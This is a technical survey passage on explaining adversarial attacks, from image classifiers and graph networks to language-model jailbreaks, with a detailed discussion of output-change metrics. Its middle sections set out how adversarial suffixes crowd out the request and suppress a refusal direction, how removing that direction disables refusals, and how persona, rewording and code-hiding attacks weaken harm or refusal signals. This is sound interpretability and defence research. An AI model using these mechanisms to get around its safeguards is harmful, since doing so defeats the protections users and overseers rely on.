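| KL divergence from the original output | 0 | 1.06 | 0.31 | 71% |

All three percentages are correct, but a researcher who saw only one could call the layer a minor contributor or the main one, depending on which percentage they saw.

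*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023), which did not study attacks, found that the choice of metric can also determine which components researchers notice. One test gave GPT-2 small, an early language model, sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the next word should be "Mary". The corrupted version replaced the second "John" with "Mary". Earlier work had identified two attention heads (components that move information between words) that make the correct answer less likely. Activation patching detected both heads when its effect was measured by logit difference or KL divergence, but only one when it was measured by probability.

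The researchers missed one head when they measured probability because the average probability of the original answer was already down to 0.03 in the corrupted run, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by 0.03 at most. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, which meant a fall of at least 0.027. The missed head lowered the probability by 0.022. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability of the original answer fell to 0.0005. They could then detect neither head using probability, but still found both using logit difference.

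Successful attacks on image classifiers often leave the correct answer with a probability near zero. Once a network is 99% confident that a pig is an airliner, the probability of "pig" can't fall by more than one percentage point, so measuring changes in that probability would almost entirely miss components that work against the correct answer. Zhang and Nanda recommend logit difference, the gap between the two answers' logits, which also cancels out the effect of any component that raises both logits equally.

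In another test, they had GPT-2 XL complete facts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and patched several neighbouring layers together at each token position. When the corrupted prompt replaced "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum", patching the last token of the subject had 4.33 times as much effect as patching the middle ones by probability, but only 1.22 times as much by logit difference. When random noise corrupted the subject instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the last token had more effect than the middle ones by probability but less by logit difference.

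Zhang and Nanda advise against corrupting a prompt with noise where a natural replacement exists, because noise can put a model into internal states that never occurred in training and disrupt the mechanism being studied. This advice is hard to follow when studying an attack. The attacked image may produce internal states as unusual as those from a noisy prompt, and replacing it with a more natural input would remove the attack being explained.

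### When two components can each do the job

Patching one component at a time can miss a cause. Suppose an attack raises two components, a and b, from 0 to 1, and a later unit pushes towards "airliner" by the smaller of 1 and a + b. Restoring either component to 0 leaves the push at 1, because the other is enough by itself. Each component therefore appears irrelevant when patched alone, but restoring both removes the push.

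Copying activations from the attacked run into the clean one would reveal both components here, since either alone produces the full effect. But it would miss both if they fed a unit like max(0, p + q − 1), where neither change has any effect without the other. A careful study would therefore copy in both directions. Zhang and Nanda tested only copying clean activations into corrupted runs.

In GPT-2 XL, patching 3, 5 or 10 neighbouring layers together gave peak effects 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as large as the sum of the effects of patching each layer separately. Redundancy is one possible reason. The researchers suggest that joint patching may stop corrupted information from flowing between the layers, or that the layers may carry out a step together that none can do alone. The larger effect therefore measures the whole group and gives little evidence about which layer in it matters. Testing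 every combination soon becomes impractical, because a model with 144 components has 10,296 pairs and almost half a million groups of three.

### Attacks that people can read

In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2022) designed attacks that a person could describe, instead of trying to interpret an attack that looks like noise. Rather than changing pixels directly, they changed the internal activations of an image generator, a network that turns a list of numbers into a realistic picture. This gave them patches with recognisable shapes and objects. They trained each patch to produce a chosen wrong label on many different pictures, so it couldn't rely on the details of one photograph. They set no norm limit on the change, but by default a patch covered only a sixteenth of the picture.

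The patches still worked when printed. The researchers made 100 patches, printed the ten that worked best, and photographed each beside nine household objects. The network's average confidence in the wrong label was 31%, with a standard deviation of 32 percentage points, so some patches or objects worked much better than others. Digitally pasting in a small natural picture of the target class instead gave an average confidence of only 0.24%, so the network was responding to something other than a small picture of the target.

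Researchers looked at patches that made a ResNet-50 mistake bees for flies and noticed coloured balls in them. If the balls were responsible, a natural object with coloured circles should cause the same mistake. They pasted a traffic light into a photograph of a bee, and the network went from 55% confidence in "bee" to 97% in "fly". This is a much better test than asking whether an explanation looks plausible, because the researchers used the explanation to make a new attack and the attack worked.

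The evidence is still limited. Casper and colleagues report four such cases. For each pasted object, they average the target's confidence over only the six pictures, out of 50, where the object raised it most. They tried up to ten natural objects for most of the cases, and a person had to spot the pattern and choose the object. They call the evaluation a proof of concept, and note that finding good patches takes time and screening and that the quality of the image generator limits the method.

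A follow-up benchmark, *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), planted 12 trojans, hidden flaws that a particular trigger sets off, so that the right answers were known. It then compared how well different tools helped people find them. Feature-level attacks did best overall. Tools that generate revealing pictures also did better than attribution maps, but they still had much room for improvement.

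Feature-level attacks can only reveal weaknesses that people can recognise. The coloured circles explain why a traffic light makes a network label a bee as a fly, but not why faint noise makes a network label a pig as an airliner. The same network may have both weaknesses for different reasons. If Ilyas and colleagues are right about non-robust features, many of the patterns that ordinary attacks exploit have no description that would be meaningful to a person.

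## What makes attacks on language models and graph models harder to explain?

An image classifier takes numbers that can change by any small amount and gives one answer. A graph network, a model for linked items such as papers that cite each other, takes links that are either present or absent, and one link can affect the answers for many items. A language model takes whole words or pieces of words, and its output becomes part of its input as the reply grows. Because of these differences, much of the reasoning that worked for images does not apply, especially reasoning based on small steps along a gradient.

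### One link, many answers

Graph networks are often used to sort papers by topic, using the words in each paper and the citations between them. Each paper is a node and each citation is an edge. In every layer, the network mixes each node's numbers with those of its neighbours, usually by some kind of average. This is called message passing. Suppose every node has ten neighbours and an attacker adds one edge. After one layer, only the two nodes it joins have changed. After two layers, the change has reached their 20 other neighbours, and after three it can have reached 202 nodes in total. The network can therefore misclassify a paper even if the attacker didn't change that paper's words or citations.

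Averaging also makes some edge changes much more damaging than others. Suppose a biology paper has the value 1, a physics paper has the value −1, and a paper's score is the average of its own value and its neighbours'. A biology paper that cites one other biology paper scores 1. Removing that citation leaves the score at 1, but adding a citation to a physics paper lowers it to 0.33, and adding three lowers it to −0.2.

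Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Graph Data*, found the same pattern in real attacks. The attacks mostly added edges, which tended to join nodes with little in common. They therefore proposed deleting edges between very dissimilar nodes before classification, a defence that worked well against the attacks of the time.

An attacker who knows about the filter can get around it, though. One way to measure similarity is to divide the number of words two papers share by the number that appear in at least one of them. A biology paper with the words "cell", "protein" and "method" and a physics paper with "quark", "field" and "method" have a similarity of 1/5. A filter that deletes only edges with zero similarity would keep an edge between them, and the physics paper would still pull the average down. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler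 and colleagues (2022) adapted attacks to seven defences, including this kind of filter, and found that most were at best marginally better than no defence.

The early attacks joined dissimilar nodes because nothing discouraged it, though they could have worked without doing so. The averaging part of the explanation still holds, since a neighbour from the wrong class shifts the average even if it passes the filter. But the visible pattern came partly from how the attacks searched, and researchers could easily have attributed it to the network.

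### Text has no small steps

A language model turns each token into a vector, and we can compute a gradient with respect to that vector. But an attacker who can only type has to replace the whole token, which may change the vector a lot. Suppose a score depends on a token's position e along some line as e − e². At e = 0 the slope is 1, so the gradient predicts that switching to a token at e = 2 will raise the score by 2, but the switch lowers it by 2.

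This also means that researchers can't halve a word swap to see how much of the effect is left, as they can with the perturbation in an attack on a picture. Deleting a word doesn't isolate its effect either, because it moves every later word to a new position.

Attacks on language models are also hard to explain because each word of a reply affects the words that follow. Suppose an attack directly influences only the first word, raising the chance that it is "Sure" from 1% to 60%. The model gives a harmful answer 90% of the time after "Sure" and 2% of the time after any other opening. The attack therefore raises the chance of a harmful answer from about 3% to 55%. Another attack might produce the same figures by directly influencing every word, and telling the two apart requires experiments inside the model.

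### Attention and the refusal direction

Most language models are transformers, which keep a vector for each token and update it layer by layer. Information passes between tokens only through attention. For each token, an attention head assigns weights to that token and all earlier ones, and adds a weighted sum of information from them to the token's vector. The weights add up to 1, so giving more weight to one part of the prompt leaves less for the rest.

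In a chat model, a few fixed template tokens always separate the user's message from the reply. By themselves, these tokens contain no information about the request, but the model computes the first word of its reply from the last of them. Much of the information that determines whether the model answers or refuses therefore has to reach these few tokens.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked there for a signal of refusal. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted:

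r = (average for harmful instructions) − (average for harmless instructions)

This gives one candidate for each layer and template token. They kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on a separate set of instructions. To test it, they removed the direction from every activation x,

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. If r̂ is (1, 0), for example, this turns (3, 4) into (0, 4). In 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters, removing the direction sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding r made the models refuse harmless ones. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

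These experiments show that the direction controls refusal, but they don't show what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues note that it could stand for "harm" or "danger", or for something with no simple name. Describing refusal as a single direction is also a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 categories of refusal and found that they differed. The directions for safety refusals were closer to one another than to those for refusals over a missing ability or an unclear request. Steering a model along any of the directions still had a similar effect, which the paper attributes to a core that all the categories share.

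Arditi and colleagues then used the direction to study an adversarial suffix, a string of apparent nonsense that makes a model comply with a harmful request when added to the end of it. They ran 128 harmful requests through Qwen 1.8B Chat with no suffix, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The refusal signal at the last token stayed high with the random suffix but fell to about the level of harmless requests with the adversarial one. The adversarial suffix also caused the eight attention heads that normally contributed most to the signal to shift their attention weight from the request to the suffix. The researchers tested only one adversarial suffix on one small model and did not claim a full explanation.

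### What a suffix does just before the reply

*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) studied the same kind of attack on a much larger scale. It tested 1,200 suffixes, each computed for a single harmful request to Gemma2-2B, on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. The paper calls this share a suffix's universality.

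To trace how a suffix takes effect, researchers took 1,000 successful attacks and stopped one later part of the text at a time from attending to the suffix. Nearly every attack failed when they blocked the template tokens. Blocking other parts, including the first words of the reply, made attacks fail only occasionally.

The suffix does more than produce an agreeable first word, like the one in the invented example, though the opening matters too. When the researchers forced the reply to start with "Sure", blocking the route still made almost all the attacks fail. When they supplied a whole agreeing phrase, blocking the route stopped more than 60% of attacks for most suffixes.

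They also ran the test in the other direction, using activation patching. For 300 pairs of failed and successful attacks on the same request, they copied the attention outputs at the template tokens from the successful attack into the failed one. In most pairs, this made the failed attack succeed. The mechanism is therefore concentrated in a few tokens, at least for this kind of attack.

Next they measured how much each part of the prompt contributed there. Let Y be the total attention output at the last template token in some layer, and Y(T) the part that comes from a group of tokens T. The dominance of T is

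D(T) = Y(T) · Y / ‖Y‖²

If the request contributes (1, 0) and the suffix contributes (3, 4), the total is (4, 4), and the dominance scores are 0.125 and 0.875. The scores always add up to 1, but one can be negative and the other greater than 1, so they are not strictly shares. If the request contributed (−1, 0) instead, its score would be −0.1 and the suffix's would be 1.1.

The computed suffixes had over 1.5 times the dominance of other suffixes of similar length, including handwritten text that demanded compliance. In some layers, nearly all of the attention output came from the suffix and almost none from the request. More dominant suffixes also tended to be more universal. In Gemma's layer 20, the rank correlation across 350 suffixes was 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62). In layer 21 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, it was 0.62 (0.46 to 0.74). The pattern held even among attempts that the model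 refused, so it isn't just a by-product of success.

Squaring these correlations gives 0.30 and 0.38, so dominance accounts for only about a third of the variation in the suffixes' ranking. The most universal suffixes all had very high dominance, but dominance varied widely among failed attacks. High dominance therefore seems necessary but not sufficient for a strong suffix.

An intervention gives better evidence that dominance matters. Ben-Tov and colleagues looked at the attention contributions from the user's message to the template tokens, and shrank the 1% with the largest weights to a tenth of their size. On prompts chosen so that 60% of attacks succeeded, the success rate fell to 9% in Gemma2, 16% in Qwen2.5 and 24% in Llama 3.1. Scores on two tests of ordinary ability fell by at most about two percentage points. But dominance measures only how much the suffix contributes. The researchers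 leave open which directions the suffix strengthens and what part the layers' other components play.

### Which suffixes transfer?

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) looked at direction instead in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. For each of four models, they computed 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, then tried each of the 10,000 suffixes on the 99 requests it was not made for. This gave 990,000 cases per model.

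They described each case with three numbers: how strongly the request alone activates the refusal direction (the starting value), how far the suffix moves the activations back along that direction (the push), and how far it moves them at right angles to it (the sideways shift). If the refusal direction is (1, 0) and a suffix moves the activations from (5, 1) to (2, 5), the starting value is 5, the push is 3 and the sideways shift is 4.

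They fitted a logistic regression that predicts success from the three features and allows for some requests being easier and some suffixes being stronger. Each coefficient below is the change in the log-odds of success when a feature rises by one standard deviation and the others are at their average. "Variation explained" covers the three features and their interactions. The last column also includes differences between individual requests and suffixes that the features don't capture.

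| Model | Push away from refusal | Starting refusal signal | Sideways shift | Variation explained | With individual differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 3.05 | −1.29 | 0.29 | 69% | 84% |
| Vicuna 13B | 3.45 | −4.85 | −0.78 | 50% | 87% |
| Llama 2 7B | 3.61 | −1.38 | −0.28 | 59% | 83% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.06 | −0.18 (not significant) | 0.53 | 19% | 66% |

The push affects the chance of success in every model, but by very different amounts. For an average request and suffix in Qwen, one standard deviation more push raises the fitted chance of success from about 3% to 39%. In Llama 3.2, the same increase raises it from 0.14% to 0.41%.

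The sideways shift is harder to interpret. On its own, a larger shift was associated with more success in all four models, but once the regression included the push, the shift's coefficient became negative in Vicuna and Llama 2. This is probably because suffixes that push hard also tend to move the activations in other directions, so the shift alone partly reflects the push.

Similarity of meaning between requests explained less than 5% of the variation in any model. A suffix made for one request was therefore hardly more likely to work on a similar request than on an unrelated one. Some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others. Ball and colleagues also tested whether suffixes transferred between models. From Llama 3.2 to Qwen, the push was again associated with success. From Qwen to Llama 3.2, so few transfers succeeded that none of the features had a significant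 effect.

The three features leave most of the variation in Llama 3.2 unexplained, and much of that unexplained variation comes from something particular to each request or suffix. Even where the push predicts well, it may not explain much, because it measures how far the refusal signal falls just before the model either refuses or complies, which is close to the outcome itself. Saying that an attack worked because the refusal signal fell is a little like saying that a picture was misclassified because its margin fell. Dominance comes earlier in the chain and suggests that the signal falls because the suffix crowds out the request.

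### Do other jailbreaks work the same way?

Both studies used suffixes from a single search method, called GCG, so their results may not show that jailbreaks in general succeed by crowding out the request and moving the model away from refusal. In October 2026, *Uncovering Why LLMs Fail* still described most such analyses as built around a particular refusal mechanism, attack family or component. Several other studies have examined different attacks, and no single explanation fits the results.

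Roleplay attacks put a harmful request inside a fictional or professional scenario, in ordinary language. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and measured the difference between their activations. A score of 1 means the difference is as strong with the roleplay as without it, and 0 means it has vanished along the original direction. In the later layers of three models, when an attack overcame a refusal, the score was 0.75 to 0.80 over the request itself but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the tokens just before the reply. When the model still refused, the score just before the reply was 0.26 to 0.30.

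With these roleplays, as with suffixes, the harm signal is weak where the reply begins. The mechanism seems to differ, because Ben-Tov and colleagues found much lower dominance for handwritten attacks than for computed suffixes, though they did not test these roleplays.

Chowdhury and colleagues then looked for the components responsible in Llama-3.1-8B. When they replaced the outputs of three attention heads with outputs from a prompt without the fictional scenario, harmful compliance fell by 56 percentage points. Copying the heads' outputs in the opposite direction raised compliance by only 20 points, so the heads carry an important part of the effect but not all of it. The researchers suspected that the heads distinguish acting out a scenario from analysing it. But swapping outputs between two differently worded instructions to analyse the scenario also changed compliance, so the test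 could not confirm this or establish what the heads respond to.

A wider comparison comes from Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*. They used separate directions for harmfulness, measured at the end of the request, and for refusal, measured at the template tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, they compared three families of successful attacks:

- Attacks that give the model a persona left the harm signal high and lowered the refusal signal.
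- Attacks that reword the request lowered the harm signal but left the refusal signal active.
- Attacks that hide the request in computer code lowered both, so the prompts looked much like harmless ones.

The reworded requests count against the general claim that attacks succeed by moving activations away from refusal, because by this measure the refusal signal was present and the model still complied. The harm signal often returned once the model started writing the harmful answer, and it returned strongly for the first two families.

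Chua and colleagues based a defence on their explanation, training models to activate both signals together on harmful inputs. In Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate of the rewording attack fell from 47% to 6%, but that of the code attack fell only from 35% to 29%. The smaller drop fits their account, since the code attack leaves little signal to strengthen. The larger drop is weaker evidence, because ordinary training on the same data, without linking the signals, cut the rewording attack's success rate to 5%. That training also raised the code attack's rate to 46%, so linking the signals made a visible difference only against the code attack. The study left out suffix attacks because Arditi and colleagues had already analysed one.

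Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested whether a pattern found in some attacks carries over to others. They collected 10,800 attempts covering 35 attack methods and trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict from the prompt alone whether an attempt would succeed. On new examples of familiar methods, the probes were right at least 70% of the time in all five models, and over 80% of the time in three. The researchers then trained probes on the ten most successful methods, leaving out one at a time. On the omitted method, average accuracy was usually below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. Only Mistral's model, which had no safety training, gave consistently better results.

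A probe can fail on a new method even if the mechanism is the same, for example because it has learned to recognise the style of the familiar attacks. The failures therefore don't prove Kirch and colleagues' suggestion that every method has its own mechanism. They do show that predicting success within one set of attacks is a poor test of a general explanation, which should also be tested on attacks that nobody used to develop it.

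## How can the change in output be measured on a single input?

Explaining an attack means accounting for a change in the model's output, which first requires choosing how to measure that change. In activation patching, the same layer could look like a minor contributor under one measure and the main contributor under another. The choice of measure can also determine which of two attacks looks stronger.

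Suppose a classifier has three classes and a picture belongs to the first. The logits for the original picture (the clean logits) are (4, 2, 0). Attack 1 changes them to (2, 2.1, 0) and attack 2 changes them to (1, 0.712, 0.712). Softmax turns the clean logits into probabilities of 87%, 12% and 2%. The probabilities become 45%, 49% and 6% under attack 1, and 40%, 30% and 30% under attack 2.

Write p for the clean probabilities, q for the attacked ones and y for the correct class. The common measures are:

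- **Label change:** 1 if the class with the highest logit is different after the attack, and 0 if not.
- **Fall in true-class probability:** p(y) − q(y).
- **Rise in loss:** log p(y) − log q(y), using natural logarithms.
- **Change in margin:** the attacked margin minus the clean margin.
- **Total variation distance:** ½ Σ |p(c) − q(c)|, summed over all classes. This is also the largest change in the probability of any group of classes.
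- **KL divergence from the clean output:** KL(p‖q) = Σ p(c) log(p(c)/q(c)).

| | Clean | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | correct | wrong | correct |
| True-class probability | 0.87 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Loss | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Margin | 2 | −0.1 | 0.29 |
| Total variation from clean | 0 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| KL(clean‖attacked) | 0 | 0.39 | 0.51 |

Only Attack 1 makes the classifier wrong, and it lowers the margin more, but Attack 2 has the larger effect on every other measure.

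### Why the measures disagree

Attack 1 moves most of the probability lost by the correct class to one other class, which becomes more probable than the correct class. Attack 2 takes slightly more probability from the correct class but splits it so that the other two classes each end up at 30%, still below the correct class.

The loss depends only on the probability of the correct class, so it doesn't distinguish these cases. With three classes, a loss below log 2 (0.69) guarantees a correct answer, because the correct class then has more than half the probability. A loss above log 3 (1.10) guarantees a wrong answer, because the correct class then has less than a third and some other class must have more. Both attacks produce losses between these values, where the answer can be right or wrong. With 1,000 classes, this range runs from 0.69 to 6.91.

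Total variation equals the fall in the correct class's probability here, because no other class loses probability. KL divergence weights each class by its clean probability, so the correct class also contributes the most to it. That class contributes 0.58 under attack 1 and 0.67 under attack 2, and the gains of the other two classes reduce these figures by 0.19 and 0.16 respectively.

The size of the change in margin does not show whether an attack caused an error, because that depends on the sign of the final margin. An attack that lowers the margin from 10 to 5 changes it more than one that lowers it from 1 to −0.5, but only the second causes an error. A report should therefore give the final margin as well as the change.

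Total variation and KL divergence are related by Pinsker's inequality, which *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* uses to limit how far the probability of a bad output can move:

|p(bad) − q(bad)| ≤ √(KL(p‖q)/2)

For attack 1 the limit is 0.44, close to the actual total variation of 0.42. A small total variation does not limit the KL divergence. If an attack lowers a class from 1% to zero, the total variation can be as small as 0.01 while KL(p‖q) is infinite. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) also proves a bound on vulnerability for outputs that either change or don't, and notes that the bound has no direct counterpart for a divergence.

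With many classes, KL divergence can be large because of changes that hardly affect the answer. *THAT* (2021), which proposes a training method for large image datasets, points out that the many classes with small probabilities can dominate the sum. Suppose a classifier gives the correct class 50% and each of 1,000 other classes 0.05%. If an attack raises 500 of those classes to 0.09% and lowers the other 500 to 0.01%, the KL divergence is 0.26, about two-thirds of its value for attack 1. The correct class still has 50%, and each of the others has moved by only 0.04 percentage points.

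### The direction of KL divergence

KL divergence isn't symmetric. KL(clean‖attacked) is large when the attack takes probability away from classes the model had favoured, while KL(attacked‖clean) is large when the attack gives probability to classes the model had almost ruled out. In the example, KL(attacked‖clean) is 0.49 for attack 1 and 0.85 for attack 2. Both versions rank the attacks in the same order, but the gap is much wider here because attack 2 raises the probability of the third class from 2% to 30%.

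The direction of the KL divergence can also change which of two attacks appears to have the larger effect. For example, suppose the clean probabilities are 90%, 9% and 1%, and one attack changes them to 50%, 49% and 1% while another changes them to 60%, 9% and 31%. KL(clean‖attacked) is larger for the first attack (0.38 against 0.33), but KL(attacked‖clean) is larger for the second (0.82 against 0.54).

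Papers don't always compute the KL divergence in the same direction, even for the same method. TRADES, a form of adversarial training introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019), penalises a network for differences between its clean and attacked outputs. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) writes this penalty as KL(clean‖attacked), while *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) writes it as KL(attacked‖clean). The original paper allows either order. A KL divergence figure therefore means little unless the paper states the direction.

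### What happens when the logits change scale

Multiplying every logit by ten leaves every label as it was, on every possible input, so the same perturbations fool the classifier. But it changes all the other measures:

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 1, logits × 10 | Attack 2, logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label changes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Change in margin | −2.1 | −1.7 | −21 | −17 |
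| Fall in true-class probability | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| Rise in loss | 0.66 | 0.77 | 1.31 | 0.11 |
| KL(clean‖attacked) | 0.39 | 0.51 | 1.31 | 0.11 |

Attack 1 now has the larger effect on every measure. When the logits are multiplied by a large constant, softmax gives nearly all the probability to the class with the highest logit, so the probabilities mostly reflect which class is ahead. Doubling the logits is enough to reverse the order of the two attacks. Which attack "changes the output more" therefore depends partly on a constant that doesn't affect the classifier's decisions.

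Real networks differ in scale too. In *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021) compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The adversarially trained network had much smaller margins between its top two logits, with many near zero and few above five. Yet its robust accuracy was 41.5%, while the ordinary network's was zero, so anyone comparing raw margins would have picked the wrong network as safer. Within the adversarially trained network, pictures with larger margins were more resistant to attack. Margins are therefore more useful for comparing pictures on one network than for comparing networks.

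The scale of the logits also affects how well an attack can search. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) enlarged the logits of a film-review classifier until its average confidence rose from 97% to 99.98%. Its accuracy under TextFooler, an attack that replaces words, rose from 18% to 54%. Enlarging the logits did not change the classifier's answer to any input, so it could not have become more robust. Its probabilities hardly moved when the attack tried a new word, so the attack had little to guide its search.

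To fix this, the researchers divided the logits by a constant, the temperature, chosen to minimise the loss on clean examples. They ran the attack on this rescaled copy and tested the resulting inputs on the original classifier, whose accuracy fell back to 18%. This choice of temperature also makes probabilities from different models easier to compare, though equal margins may still correspond to different distances in the input.

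A defence can exploit this dependence. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) describes multiplying the logits by a new random positive number, so that an attacker who sees only the scores misjudges the gap between the top two classes. An evaluator who measures an attack's effect from those scores would misjudge the gap too.

### The difference-of-logits ratio

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed a measure that cancels the scale. It divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, and reverses the sign so that an attacker wants a larger value:

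DLR = −(z(y) − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

Multiplying all the logits by ten multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by ten, so the ratio stays the same. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the ratio either, because both differences stay the same. The ratio lies between −1 and 0 when the classifier is right and is positive when it is wrong.

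For the clean logits, the ratio is −2/4, or −0.5. For attack 1 it is 0.1/2.1, or about +0.05. For attack 2 it is −0.288/0.288, or −1. The ratio is positive only for attack 1, the successful attack, and this holds at any scale of the logits. But attack 2 lowers the ratio from −0.5 to −1, which implies that it moved the picture away from an error, even though the margin fell from 2 to 0.29.

This happens because the ratio depends on the third-highest logit. If the second and third logits are equal, the ratio is −1 however close they are to the first. For example, logits of (100, 0, 0) and (1, 0.999, 0.999) both give −1. The ratio therefore does not indicate how large the margin is, which is the information that a change of scale would distort. It also needs at least three classes, and it is undefined when the top three logits are equal.

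Croce and Hein designed the ratio to guide attacks, and it works well for that purpose. They attacked 43 image classifiers trained to resist L∞ attacks, using a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Average robust accuracy, which is lower when the attack is stronger, was 54.0% with cross-entropy loss, 49.5% with the margin and 48.5% with the ratio. On individual classifiers, the margin was sometimes worse than the ratio by as much as 21 percentage points and never better by more than five.

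Another way to avoid the problem is to measure the input's distance to the decision boundary, since rescaling the logits doesn't change it. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) presents an attack that searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and proves that rescaling or shifting the logits doesn't affect the attack's result. However, this distance doesn't measure the effect of a given perturbation.

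### True label or clean output?

The fall in true-class probability, the rise in loss and the change in margin all depend on the true label, while total variation and KL divergence compare the attacked output only with the clean one. This difference is small if the classifier is right and very confident on the clean input. KL(p‖q) becomes the cross-entropy loss when the clean output p is replaced with a distribution that gives the true label 100%, which is why the two were equal when the logits were multiplied by ten.

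When the classifier starts out wrong, a perturbation can reduce the loss while producing a large KL divergence from the clean output. Suppose the first class is correct and a perturbation changes the logits from (2, 2.1, 0) to (4, 2, 0). The loss falls by 0.66 because the perturbation corrects the error, but the KL divergence from the clean output is 0.49, which is a substantial change.

KL divergence can also rise when the classifier becomes more confident in a correct answer. *Understanding and Improving Virtual Adversarial Training* (2019) proves that in a two-class linear model, the KL divergence from the clean output grows whether the input moves towards the decision boundary or away from it, and that for small steps it grows more towards the boundary. For example, if the correct class starts with a probability of 73%, lowering its logit by 1 brings the probability to 50% and gives a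 KL divergence of 0.11, while raising the logit by 1 brings it to 88% and gives 0.08.

Using the clean output as the reference rewards classifiers whose output never changes, even when it is wrong. Zhang, Xing and colleagues describe inputs on a line that belong to two classes in alternating short stretches. A classifier that always gives the same answer gets a perfect score on this measure, although it is wrong half the time with or without an attack. A classifier that follows the stretches exactly is always right on clean inputs, but an attacker can make it wrong on all of them.

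Comparing the perturbed output with the clean output doesn't require a label. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, used KL(clean‖perturbed) for this reason, to train networks partly on unlabelled data. They searched for the perturbation that changed the output most, in any way. The documentation for the *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), a software library of attacks and defences, therefore warns that this method is not intended to cause misclassification.

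A large divergence may be a good sign. In *Inverse Language Modeling towards Robust and Grounded LLMs*, Gabrielli, Sestito and Masi (2025) studied attacks that find a nonsense prompt which makes a chosen continuation more likely than the original prompt did. They measured the KL divergence between the model's outputs for the two prompts, and treated a higher value as better because it meant that the model distinguished sense from nonsense. An effective attack of this kind lowers the loss on the chosen continuation, so the change in loss has the opposite sign from that of an attack that makes an image classifier wrong.

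### Comparing the attack with random noise

Any perturbation changes the output a little, so a measured change needs a baseline. The usual baseline is random noise of the same size, drawn several times, but size depends on the norm. PGD with an L∞ budget of 8/255 often changes most pixel values by nearly the full amount. Noise drawn uniformly between −8/255 and 8/255 has the same L∞ limit but, on average, about 58% of the L2 length of a perturbation that changes every value by 8/255. Randomly moving each value up or down by the full 8/255 would match that perturbation in both norms.

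Noise of equal size is also an easy baseline to beat in high dimensions. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) measures resistance to noise as the distance an input must move in a random direction before its label changes, and compares this with the shortest such distance in any direction. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) reports that a linear classifier with random weights tolerates noise with an L2 length of roughly √d times the input's distance from the boundary, where d is the number of input values. Experiments on deep image classifiers agreed with the predictions. For a 32 × 32 colour image, √d is about 55. Beating random noise therefore shows that the direction of a perturbation matters, but nearly any direction computed from the network's gradient would beat it too.

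The size of an attack's effect relative to that of noise depends on the measure. Miyato and colleagues show that near the original picture, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the perturbation. Halving a small perturbation therefore halves the change in margin but quarters the KL divergence. The attack on the linear classifier changed the score 55 times as much as typical noise did, so at a small budget its KL divergence would be about 3,000 times that of the noise. Because the same perturbations can give such different ratios, the measure needs to be reported with the ratio.

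### Outputs other than a single label

For a continuous output, such as a predicted distance, the simplest measure is the size of the change in its own units. KL divergence requires an assumption about the spread of the output. If the model predicts a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and the attack moves only its mean, KL divergence is the squared change divided by 2σ². Moving a predicted distance from 20 to 26 metres gives 4.5 if σ is 2 metres and 0.5 if σ is 6. An object detector returns a list of boxes with labels, so an attack can delete a real object, invent one, move a box or change its label. The documentation for HEART, a library for testing the robustness of image models, recommends mean average precision, a standard summary of detection accuracy, and separate measures for invented, missing and misclassified objects. On a single picture, counting these errors is clearer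 than using a combined score. A segmentation model labels every pixel, and the share of pixels whose label changes can be misleading. If a pedestrian covers 1% of a street scene and an attack removes them, only 1% of the labels change, but the overlap between the predicted and true outlines of the pedestrian falls to zero.

### Which measure for which purpose?

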